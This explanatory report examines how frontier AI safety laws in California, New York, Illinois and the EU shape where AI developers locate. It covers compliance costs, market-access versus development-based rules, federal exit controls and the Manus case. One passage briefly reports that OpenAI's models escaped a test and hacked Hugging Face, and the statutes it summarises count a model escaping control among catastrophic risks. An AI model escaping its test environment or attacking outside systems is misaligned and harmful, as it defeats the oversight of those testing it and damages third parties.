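# How AI safety regulation affects where firms locate and how they compete for talent

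## What the rules require and what can move

AI safety regulation consists of binding rules meant to reduce harm from AI systems, such as duties to test models, report accidents, hire auditors or guard a model against theft. Most of the rules discussed here apply to frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. Complying takes money, time and the attention of skilled staff. When one state or country imposes such rules and its neighbour does not, a company has some reason to shift its work to the neighbour, and opponents of regulation have often warned that AI companies would do so. Economists use the term regulatory arbitrage for moving an activity to a place with lighter rules while still serving the original market. When this succeeds, the place with stricter rules loses jobs even though the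 product is still sold there.

How easily an AI company could do this depends on which part of the company moves and on what makes the rule apply.

### Four things that can move

A company can move its legal headquarters by reincorporating in another state or country, without relocating any employees. Researchers are harder to move because they have homes, visas and families, and many want to work near others in their field. The computing hardware sits in data centres that take years and a great deal of electricity to set up, but engineers can run it remotely, so a team in one state can train a model in another. A company can also withhold a model from one market, or launch it there months late, without moving any people or hardware.

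A company might be registered in Delaware, employ its researchers in San Francisco, run its largest data centre in Texas and have many of its customers in Paris. News that it "has left" a state can therefore mean several things. If it changes only its registration, its research stays where it was. If it builds a data centre elsewhere, the reason may be cheap power more than any safety rule. Losing researchers is more serious for a region whose economy depends on expertise, and withholding a product hurts local users without disrupting the laboratory's work.

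### Two kinds of rule

A development-based rule applies to companies that build a model in a particular place, so a company can avoid it by building the model elsewhere. That means moving its hardware, its researchers or both, depending on how the law defines development. A market-access rule applies to any company that offers a model in that place, wherever the company built it, so the company has to give up its customers there to avoid the rule.

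The European Union's AI Act is clearly a market-access rule. According to the law firm Cooley, it applies globally to companies that place AI on the EU market, so a developer in California can't avoid it by moving to Nevada or Singapore.

None of the main frontier statutes applies solely on the basis of where a model is developed. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* comes closest. It covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". Any one of these conditions is enough, and only the first concerns development. A laboratory that moved from Manhattan to New Jersey would stay under the law for as long as it offered its model to New Yorkers. On a plain reading, the law would also cover a laboratory that kept its researchers in Manhattan and released nothing. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency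 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the law as applying to developers who make their models available in New York, which is narrower than the text.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer by what the company has trained. It has no clause about location, which leaves open how far its duties reach beyond the state. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York's law does have such a clause, and suggests it could help the law survive a challenge under the Dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional doctrine that limits how far a US state may burden interstate trade. The reach of California's law matters less for a company with both offices and sales in the state.

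A market-access rule binds more strongly when the market is larger. Illinois has passed a similar law, and its lawmakers estimate that the three states together account for roughly 40 percent of the US AI market (Dougherty 2026). A developer with $10 billion in annual US sales, spread in that proportion, would lose about $4 billion a year in sales by withdrawing from all three. Withdrawal makes sense only if compliance costs more than the profit on those sales.

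Market-access rules don't cover a model that a company never releases and uses only for its own research. The three state laws partly close this gap by requiring large developers to assess the risks of internal use and send summaries to a state office.

### The laws in December 2026

California, New York and Illinois have similar statutes on frontier AI. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They define a frontier model as one whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and they place most duties on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each statute targets catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths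 or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model assisting with weapons, committing serious misconduct such as a cyberattack without supervision, or escaping control.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Starts 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | General-purpose duties in force since August 2025 |
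| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | As in California | As in California | Providers of general-purpose models; extra duties for "systemic risk" models, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Time limit for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
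| Trigger | No clause on place | Model developed, deployed or operating in the state | Developing, deploying or operating in the state, for the filing duty; no clause for the rest | Placing a model on the EU market |

California's law is thus the only one of the three in force. The governor described it as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Its central requirement is a frontier AI framework, in which a large developer must explain how it tests for dangerous capabilities, at what thresholds it acts, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. It must also publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, including a summary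 of the risk assessments. Every three months, or on another schedule it sets, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use of its models. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the company must alert the authorities within 24 hours. It must also give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns, and send monthly updates to anyone who raises one.

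California's law does not set a level of safety that a model must reach. A company can be penalized for breaking its own framework, so how demanding the law is depends partly on what the company chose to promise.

Governor Hochul signed the current version of New York's law on 27 March 2026, replacing most of the December 2025 version (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). It closely follows California's law but gives developers less time to report incidents. It also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services. Large developers must file a statement of ownership and contacts with the office every two years and share its running costs. Those that fail to file face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The office may adopt further reporting rules, so New York's requirements could grow without a new statute.

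Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring a yearly independent audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) single out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to unredacted documents to examine whether the company has substantially complied and how good its internal controls are. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

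The EU sets two tiers of duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Every provider must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also run evaluations that include adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, secure the model and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The computing threshold for this second tier is a tenth of the American one. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, counts such differences in definition and scope, which can look small, among the significant obstacles to past legislation.

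Even the scope of the reporting duty is unclear. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, this may be part of the reason OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software library service. A company facing an unclear rule can reduce its burden by reading the rule narrowly, which is much cheaper than moving.

The EU has delayed other parts of the Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants. According to AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for one large group of systems and from 2028 for the rest. The delay does not cover the general-purpose duties.

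In the United States, a company weighing a costly move to escape a state AI law has to consider the chance that the law will not last, because the federal government may challenge or override it. In December 2025, President Trump created a task force to challenge state AI laws that are not "minimally burdensome" (Brennen, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, 2026). A draft bill of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would override certain state laws on AI development for three years while building on the states' approach to frontier models (Mondaq, *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI*, 2026).

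### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine sets out its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks, biology and chemistry.
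2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and sees that the company acts on them.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding, but it has no penalties or supervising agency. According to National Law Review, it also sets no qualifications for auditors and does not require companies to publish the results. The commitment applies to the signatories wherever they operate, so moving a laboratory would not release them from it, though no court would enforce it. The accord still bears on location because six large companies have accepted outside evaluation in principle, which makes Illinois's audit less of an extra burden.

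### What compliance costs

Reliable estimates of compliance costs are scarce. The three state laws contain no estimate of what a developer will spend. Levi and colleagues call the framework and the audit the most burdensome parts of the Illinois law but do not estimate the cost of either. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it published estimates for high-risk systems. It expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth about €170,000, and verification to cost another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of between 5 and 9 percent of the system's value. These estimates for a modest commercial product cannot simply be scaled up to a frontier model, whose developer writes one framework for products used by millions of people.

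A hypothetical developer that assigns 40 full-time staff to these duties at $500,000 each, including overheads, and pays $5 million for an audit would spend $25 million a year. That is 5 percent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold and 0.05 percent for one with $50 billion. Much of the work is the same whatever the company's size, so the burden is heaviest for developers near the threshold. A $1 million state fine would likewise be 0.2 percent of revenue for the smaller company and 0.002 percent for the larger, whereas the EU's maximum fine of 3 percent would be $1.5 billion for the larger company.

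Only the costs a company would not have borne anyway matter to its decision to move, and these are smaller than the total. The California Legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. A developer may put the required disclosures into the system card, the technical document that usually accompanies a new model. Illinois's law "closely mirrors" those of California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so staff can reuse much of one state's paperwork in the next. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue that costs should fall further, since future AI systems will be able to do many compliance tasks cheaply and without supervision. Their forecast fits drafting and record-keeping better than deciding whether a model is safe to release.

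### A small labour market

Staff may be harder to find than money. Only a small number of companies have trained models on the scale these laws describe, and people learn much of the work by doing it there. Safety teams also compete with product teams for the same people, at very high pay, because an engineer who can work out whether a model would help someone make a weapon can often help make models more capable. New rules add to the demand, since developers need people to run the assessments and Illinois requires auditors to employ or contract with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. This expertise takes years to acquire, so a company that needs more of it soon has to recruit mostly from other laboratories, universities, government, or its own research teams.

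## How a rule changes a company's decision to move

A company that moves to escape a rule saves the cost of complying with it. Against that saving it has to set the price of the move and a loss of productivity, since it leaves behind the recruits, suppliers and rivals that surrounded it. Economists use the word agglomeration for the gain in productivity that firms and workers get from being near others in the same trade. A company gains by moving only if:

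compliance cost avoided > cost of moving + productivity lost by leaving the cluster

### A worked example

Take an invented company that plans five years ahead and counts a dollar in year five as equal to a dollar today. Moving would cost it $100 million once and $30 million a year in lost productivity, which makes $250 million over the five years. If the rule costs C million dollars a year, moving pays when:

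5C > 100 + (5 × 30), so C > 50

If moving costs $250 million, a company escaping a rule that costs it $40 million a year would save only $200 million over five years, so the move would not be worthwhile. At $60 million a year, it would save $300 million and gain $50 million overall. The move breaks even at $50 million a year, twice the $25 million that the previous section's hypothetical developer spends on 40 compliance staff and an outside audit. Discounting future money at 10 percent a year raises the threshold to about $56 million, because the company pays for the move at the start and collects the savings later.

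Moving saves a company compliance costs only while the rule is in force. Suppose Congress overrides the rule after two years and the company stays in its new location. It has saved two years of compliance costs but still bears the full $250 million cost of the move, so the move saves money only if complying would have cost more than $125 million a year.

A safety rule can cost a company more than staff and audits. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list several other costs that developing AI responsibly can bring, including losing a lead over rivals, accepting limits on a product's performance, and giving up a lucrative product. The lost lead could easily be the largest. If a new model earns $100 million a month in profit, a rule that delays its release by one month a year costs four times as much as the compliance team and the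 audit together. This estimate assumes that being first is an advantage, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that later entrants sometimes do better. The three state laws mostly require documents, reports and audits, which a company can prepare while it finishes a model, so they should cause little delay. A law that made companies wait for approval before release would give them a much stronger reason to move.

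The costs on the other side of the inequality may fall. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* argues that companies will find it easier to choose where they operate as AI agents do more of the work, because agents can switch between data centres and have no homes or families to keep them in place. If that cut the invented company's yearly productivity loss from $30 million to $10 million, its threshold would drop from $50 million to $30 million. The article's example is Delaware, where a company that wanted to leave once needed the approval of every shareholder. Since 2022 a simple majority has been enough, and Tesla and SpaceX have reincorporated in Texas. Those companies changed only their legal registration, so the example is weak evidence of how easily research teams could move.

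### When moving saves nothing

All of this assumes a development-based rule. Under a market-access rule, the invented company would spend $250 million on a move that avoids no compliance costs.

The company can avoid the rule only if it stops selling in the place that made it. Suppose it earns $400 million a year in profit from customers there. It would withdraw only if the rule cost more than that each year, which is eight times the threshold for moving.

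Some laws combine the two kinds of rule, so a company can avoid part of the cost by moving. If moving removed a fifth of the cost, the law would have to cost the hypothetical company more than $250 million a year before it gained by leaving. Moving probably removes the largest share for models that a company keeps for its own use, because it has no customers to give up. New York's law, for instance, covers an unreleased model only if the company develops or operates it in the state. A laboratory that never sells its most valuable model therefore has more to gain from leaving the state than one that sells all its models.

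### How governments respond to evasion

A government that sees companies leaving can rewrite its rule. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe this as a three-step game. First, the government regulates conduct inside its own borders, where its agencies can most easily detect and punish violations. Companies then comply, withdraw from the market, or evade the rule by moving the activity elsewhere while hoping to keep supplying the same customers. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its rule to conduct abroad. These steps may repeat several times before the situation settles.

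A company that sells bulky goods will find it hard to evade a country's rules by moving abroad. A carmaker can move its factory, but customs officers can still stop its cars at the port. Digital services cross borders much more easily, and online gambling companies have long served countries where gambling is illegal.

Google Books is an example of how evasion can succeed. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on fair use, a copyright defence that allows some copying without permission. Readers in Europe could still search the collection and see short extracts. Google avoided liability in the EU because copyright law applies country by country and the copying took place elsewhere.

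The case concerns copyright, but training an AI model resembles scanning the books because a company can do it in one country and offer the result in another. The AI Act requires a copyright policy that follows EU copyright law, but Lancieri and colleagues note that it is still unclear whether that law covers training outside the EU. This gives companies a reason to train their models elsewhere.

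Governments have also closed gaps of this kind. A US appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails that it stored in European data centres. Congress responded in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires US companies to hand over data under a warrant wherever they store it. A company that expects such a response has less reason to move. If the government extended its rule after one year, the hypothetical company would save only one year's compliance costs, and those would have to exceed $250 million for the move to be worthwhile. Lancieri and colleagues give such government responses as part of the reason evasion is fairly rare, even among companies that sell digital goods.

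The game can end in four ways:

| Outcome | When it happens |
|---|---|
| No regulation | The government sees little harm, or expects policing evasion to cost more than it gains |
| Compliance | Evasion costs too much, or companies expect the government to extend the rule |
| Some companies comply and others evade | Evasion is cheap for some companies, and the government cannot stop all of them |
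| Withdrawal from the market | Compliance costs too much, and evasion is too expensive or would fail |

The EU went almost directly to the third step with the AI Act, which mostly leaves companies to choose between complying and withdrawing.

Other governments may encourage evasion because they benefit from it. Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, and gained well-paid jobs and exports. Other EU countries bore some of the costs, and Luxembourg and the Netherlands responded with similar incentives. A company can thus help to create the lenient jurisdiction it wants to move to if the government there is willing.

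Lancieri and colleagues expect AI rules to remain fragmented, with occasional cooperation between countries that have similar interests. They think governments care too much about leading in AI to let a foreign power set the rules. Their game-theoretic model contains no cost estimates, so it helps classify cases but doesn't show how likely any outcome is.

### When one place's rules spread

Strict rules sometimes spread without any government extending them, because a company may find it cheaper to sell one product everywhere that meets the strictest standard than to make several versions. After the EU required USB-C charging ports, Apple put them on new iPhones worldwide. Moving would not free a company from such a rule, because it would still follow the rule in its new location.

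The political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect in 1995, after the state's car emissions standards. The European version is the Brussels effect. Josephson's *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* lists five conditions for the effect, drawn from the work of the legal scholar Anu Bradford. The market must be large, and its government must be able to enforce its rules and want strict ones. The thing being regulated must also be "inelastic", meaning that a company cannot escape the rules by moving it. Hazardous waste does not qualify, because a company can ship it to a country with weaker rules. Lastly, it must be hard to split the product into one version that meets the strict rules and another for the remaining markets.

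California and the EU meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Condition | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Large market | Yes: the largest state economy, with 39 million people | Yes |
| Ability to enforce | Moderate: fines of up to $1 million per violation | Strong: fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover |
| Strict standards | Partly: each company writes its own safety framework | Stricter: the most capable models need evaluations and risk reduction |
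| Target that cannot move | Uncertain for a company that leaves but keeps selling there | Yes: the rule follows sales |
| Product hard to divide | Yes for frameworks and tests, less so for releases | The same |

The last condition matters most for AI. When a company tests a model for dangerous capabilities, the results apply in every market. Once it publishes a safety framework, anyone can read it, so the company has little reason to write a weaker one for another state, such as Nevada. But it can easily release a model in one place and withhold it in another, as Apple and Meta have done in Europe. Testing and disclosure rules should therefore spread more readily than rules that restrict what a company may release.

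In 2022, Josephson estimated the chance of a California effect at about 20 percent for a rule based on the computing power used in training, and at about 80 percent both for rules on personal data in training sets and for rules like those the EU had proposed. Josephson gave two reasons for doubting the computing rule: the public seemed to have little interest in regulating large models, and a company could sell Californians an earlier copy of a model, saved before its training crossed the threshold. California has since passed a law with a computing threshold, so the first reason no longer applies. The second also looks weaker now, because the law defines a frontier developer by what it has trained, so a company that sold Californians an earlier copy would still need a safety framework.

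Rules also spread when other legislatures copy them, as New York and Illinois did with much of California's law. A developer that left California for either state would face similar duties.

### Whether the United States would let a company leave

No American state can stop a company from moving to another state, but the federal government has more power over a move abroad because it controls exports and foreign transactions. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, argues that the president could block such a move and probably would. The argument concerns a company that wants to escape the US government's reach. Such a company would have to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property with it.

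The US government could use two existing powers to obstruct a company's move abroad without a new vote in Congress. The Export Administration Regulations restrict the shipment of sensitive goods, including advanced AI chips. Carrying chips out of the country counts as an export even if the company keeps them. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president freeze assets and block transactions involving a foreign interest, after finding an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Redwood Research expects officials to interpret that phrase broadly enough to cover a frontier developer's departure. Violating either set of restrictions can lead to prison.

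The company could hardly leave in secret. Smugglers often move AI chips in batches of a few thousand, but a frontier developer would need to move millions, along with hundreds or thousands of staff. It could instead abandon its American assets and start again abroad, but Redwood Research thinks it would then lose its competitive position. Most of the data centres it relies on are in the United States. Chip manufacturers depend on American equipment and software, so the US government could press them to refuse the company's orders. Any bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States would also have to refuse the company as a customer.

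Critics have raised several objections:

- The government has allowed Nvidia to sell chips to China and American companies to build data centres in the Middle East, which suggests that it might tolerate a departure too. Redwood Research replies that chip sales earn money for American companies and that Washington can stop them later, while a company that has left is hard to bring back.
- Export rules may not currently cover model weights, in which case a company could send its most valuable property abroad legally until the president acted.
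- A company could move its headquarters and staff to Europe and go on renting computers in the United States. This would be much easier than a full departure, but the government could still cut off the computers.
- Researchers are free to leave. The French company Mistral already employs people who once worked for American laboratories, and Washington has not objected.
- The location of today's chips will matter less in a few years, when companies will need new ones, and factories outside the United States make most of those.

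The objections about rented computers and departing researchers narrow the argument most. A full and sudden departure still looks very difficult, but a company could move its work abroad gradually by opening foreign offices and hiring there. Redwood Research expects the government to resist that too, though officials would find it harder to say when ordinary expansion had become an exit. The president's emergency powers also have limits. Courts ruled against Trump's use of them for tariffs. Redwood Research responds that a tariff is a tax, whereas blocking a company's move would be a prohibition, but no court has tested that distinction on an AI developer trying to leave.

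Another reason for caution is that the argument predicts what a president would want to do. A president who disliked a state's safety law would have no reason to stop a company from moving to another state to escape it, so the federal barrier protects federal rules but not California's.

### Manus and the Chinese government

China has already contested the departure of an AI company. Manus, which makes AI agents that carry out tasks with little supervision, launched its product in March 2025 and raised $75 million the next month in a round led by the American investor Benchmark. That summer it moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore, cut most of its Chinese staff and stopped serving customers in China. In December Meta announced it would buy the company for about $2 billion.

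*China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026) suggests that Manus may have moved because of American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI, and to obtain advanced chips that the United States does not let China buy. Safety rules did not prompt the move, but the case is useful for what happened afterward.

In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine the sale. The authorities barred the two founders from leaving the country, and on 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, ordered the companies to undo the deal. By then Manus employees had joined Meta and the investors had received their money. The government relied on its power to review foreign investment, though lawyers had expected it to use export controls, according to Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS*.

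Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, explains the decision by a principle of "substance over form". Chinese officials gave less weight to Manus's Singapore address than to where it had developed its technology, where its founders and engineers came from and where it had gathered its data. On all three, they could treat it as a Chinese business. The separation took months, and Manus became independent again on 1 September. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) reports that its parent company then raised more than $500 million (the headline is in Singapore dollars) from investors including the Chinese technology company Tencent.

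China then extended its rules, much as the three-step game would predict. Mondaq's *Manus案的监管逻辑与AI企业跨境资本运作的合规路径*, a Chinese-language legal commentary, describes new regulations on investment abroad. Under Article 13, companies need permission to transfer restricted technology by sending technical staff to work in another country, training people across borders or giving technical guidance remotely. The law now treats the movement of skilled people as a possible export of technology. Semafor's *China tightens rules on outbound investment* adds that Beijing is reportedly restricting foreign travel by AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek.

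These controls have not stopped Chinese founders from leaving. Hindustan Times' *China's AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country* reports that they now relocate more discreetly, and some bring in co-founders of other nationalities. Others arrive in Singapore with only an idea and build the company there, giving up Chinese grants and subsidies. A government can make it very hard for an established company to leave, but it has little leverage over a founder who has not yet built anything at home. Strict exit controls may therefore keep existing companies in the country while leading new founders to start theirs abroad.

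The Manus case supports part of Redwood Research's argument, since it shows a government undoing a completed transaction beyond its borders. But the order reversed the sale to an American company and did not itself require Manus to move its headquarters back to China. Beijing also had power over founders still within its reach. Washington's strongest tools are chips and banking, and it might hesitate to use them against a company moving to an allied country.

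### When a threat to leave works

A threat to leave is credible if the company would gain by carrying it out once the rule took effect. A threat to move is credible if the rule costs more than the threshold, moving would remove that cost, and no government is likely to block the exit or extend the rule. A threat to withdraw from a market is credible if compliance would cost more than the profit earned there. California's present law seems to cost a large developer too little to make either threat credible.

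A company's threat to build its next office or data centre in another state may be believable even when a threat to close its present one is not. The new site has to go somewhere, so the company pays no moving cost by choosing another state. In the worked example, this leaves only the lost productivity, and the threshold falls from $50 million to $30 million a year.

An empty threat to leave can still succeed, because only the company has a good idea of how much productivity it would lose by moving, and it has an incentive to understate the figure. Suppose a safety rule would prevent $1 billion a year in expected harm across the country, including $100 million in the state considering the rule. If the company and its staff pay $1.5 billion a year in state taxes, and legislators see a 10 percent chance that they would leave, the state's expected loss is $150 million a year in tax revenue.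 The legislators may well drop the rule, even if the company never intended to leave and the rule would have made the country as a whole much safer.

The federal government would get more of the benefit and has the power to block an exit, so Redwood Research concludes that companies can no longer bargain by threatening to leave the country. That holds only if officials are willing to block an exit. They may prefer to soften a rule if they fear that blocking one company would lead new founders to start abroad, as some Chinese founders now do.

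State legislators cannot stop a company from leaving, but they can choose what triggers the rule. Under a market-access rule, which applies to any company that sells in the state, a company has to threaten to give up its customers there rather than move its staff. Legislators can judge that threat more easily because they can estimate a company's sales in their state much better than its losses from leaving San Francisco.

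## Whether companies have moved in response to regulation

Companies and trade groups have warned for years that AI safety laws would drive developers away. So far, no frontier developer appears to have closed its headquarters or a research office to avoid such a law. But the warnings have hardly been tested, because California's governor vetoed the strictest bill, legislators softened others before passing them, and the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect.

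### The warnings about SB 1047

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. Its opponents predicted different kinds of departure. OpenAI (2024) told the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". The company did not say that it would itself leave. OpenAI also quoted Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from California, who saw "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release models in the state. In a letter published by CCIA (2024), a trade group for computer and communications companies, a coalition predicted that investment would go to other technology centres and that California would lose tax revenue.

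Lofgren's first prediction would have done California little harm, since reincorporation moves no jobs. OpenAI's prediction was more serious because it concerned people. According to Fortune (2024), Wiener called the idea that companies would flee a "tired argument" because the bill would still apply to any company that offered its services to Californians. That rebuts the claim that a developer could escape the bill by moving, but not Lofgren's second prediction, that companies would withhold their models. Investors might also have seen the state as hostile and put their money elsewhere.

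Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 over fears that it would drive away talent and investment, according to StateScoop. Warnings about these losses may have helped stop the bill, but because it never became law, nobody can check whether they were accurate.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the safety bill, although others said it would drive companies out of California. He had already shown that he was willing to leave the state. He had moved Tesla's headquarters to Texas, and in July 2024 he announced that SpaceX would follow, citing a new state law on schools and children's gender identity.

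### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, is now law in California. Legislators weakened it before passing it. According to the California Legislature, they dropped mandatory audits, raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The opposition was milder too. Some critics again said that compliance duties could push AI development out of the state. But the three business groups quoted in the legislature's analysis objected mostly to drafting: the revenue threshold, trade secrets, whistleblower rules and fines for paperwork errors. Fortune (2025) reported that Collin McCune of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned of "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes" that startups would lack the resources to navigate, which is a concern about companies that stay. Meta called the law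 "a positive step" and OpenAI said it was pleased, although trade groups whose members include some of the large AI companies asked Newsom for a veto, according to Tech Policy Press.

Since California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, two of the companies it covers have asked for more regulation. OpenAI urged the state to strengthen the law after OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Constantin, August 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In October, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the state should be able to ask a court to block a model that poses a serious risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*).

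A company planning to leave over the current law would be unlikely to ask for a stricter one. But these requests deserve somewhat less weight because OpenAI made its request after an embarrassing incident, and a large developer may welcome a rule that smaller rivals find harder to meet. McCune had warned that SB 53 would entrench the biggest companies in this way.

On 18 November 2026, Newsom proposed giving the state emergency power to shut down AI systems (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). He also proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory outside oversight and a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Such rules could delay or stop a model, so companies' calm reaction to SB 53 is a poor guide to how they would respond.

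Opponents of New York's RAISE Act made the same mix of predictions. American Innovators Network's *Protect New York's Tech Economy* said that the bill "could drive talent and capital elsewhere". Other critics expected developers to keep their most advanced models out of the state, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The coalition letter in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* also suggested that companies might hesitate to deploy advanced tools there. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that Leading the Future, a political action committee, ran advertisements saying that the bill would "crush jobs".

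Encode, an advocacy group that supported the legislation, replied that opponents had also predicted an exodus over three earlier New York measures, on children's social media feeds, health data and the right to repair electronics, and that it had not happened. It argued that companies stay for the market and the talent. The health data bill is a poor example, however, because Governor Kathy Hochul later vetoed it, so companies never had to comply with it.

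Encode's better point was that RAISE largely matched what developers had already promised to do. The bill's two sponsors made a similar argument in *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (Gounardes, 2025), citing Europe, where Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of others had voluntarily agreed to follow the EU's code of practice.

Hochul then rewrote the act to resemble California's law, as AI companies had asked. The legislature's bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final law lowered those limits to $1 million and $3 million. It does not take effect until January 2027, so it is too early to tell whether any companies will leave New York because of it.

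### OpenAI and the California attorney general

The best-documented case of an AI developer discussing leaving a state with its regulator in mind involved charity law rather than AI safety law. In 2025 OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, wanted to restructure its for-profit arm, and about $19 billion of funding depended on the change. California's attorney general was investigating whether the plan broke the state's charity law. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives were discussing a move out of California. The company said it had no plans to leave, according to *OpenAI denies that it's weighing a 'last-ditch' California exit* (Loizos, 2025).

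The two sides settled the matter on 27 October 2025 in a memorandum published by the California Attorney General (2025). The attorney general agreed not to object, and OpenAI agreed to keep the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the new company in California. OpenAI's promise is subject to the directors' duties under Delaware law, and if the directors decide to move, the nonprofit has to give the attorney general 21 days' notice.

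OpenAI had little leverage in this negotiation. It needed the attorney general's consent soon, and leaving California might not have helped, since the state supervises out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets there. A legislature considering a safety rule usually has nothing comparable to offer or withhold. The case still suggests that a developer's location can become part of a bargain even when a move is unlikely.

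### Where the developers are in late 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all still headquartered in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to StateScoop, 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies were in California when Newsom signed SB 53. The state's startups took nearly two-thirds of all US venture capital in 2025, according to Crunchbase figures reported by the Los Angeles Times. Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.3 trillion in November 2026 (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*), more than ten months after SB 53 took effect.

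None of this isolates the law's effect. Investors might have valued Anthropic even more highly without it, and AI funding grew so fast in these years that a small loss to other states would not show in the totals. The figures do rule out a large departure of companies or capital.

Developers have also opened offices in places with stricter rules. OpenAI opened offices in Paris and Munich, as well as one in Zurich, which is outside the EU. Anthropic announced offices in Paris and Munich in November 2025, three months after the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect. These offices bring developers closer to customers and recruits, and the AI Act would apply to the developers even without them.

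US immigration rules may be another reason firms hire abroad, because a researcher who cannot get a US visa can work in Paris or London. These rules cannot explain a move from California to Texas, since they are federal and apply in both states.

Palantir, a data company that sells AI software but is not a frontier developer, moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami in February 2026. Colorado had passed an AI law in 2024, mainly about discrimination in decisions such as hiring, but it had not yet taken effect. Fox Business' *AI giant Palantir moves its headquarters to Florida as tech company exodus continues* reported no explanation from the company. About 600 of Palantir's 4,429 employees had worked in Denver, and the company did not say how many would move. Fox Business attributed several billionaires' departures from California to a proposed wealth tax, but the companies they founded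 have stayed.

### How often headquarters leave California

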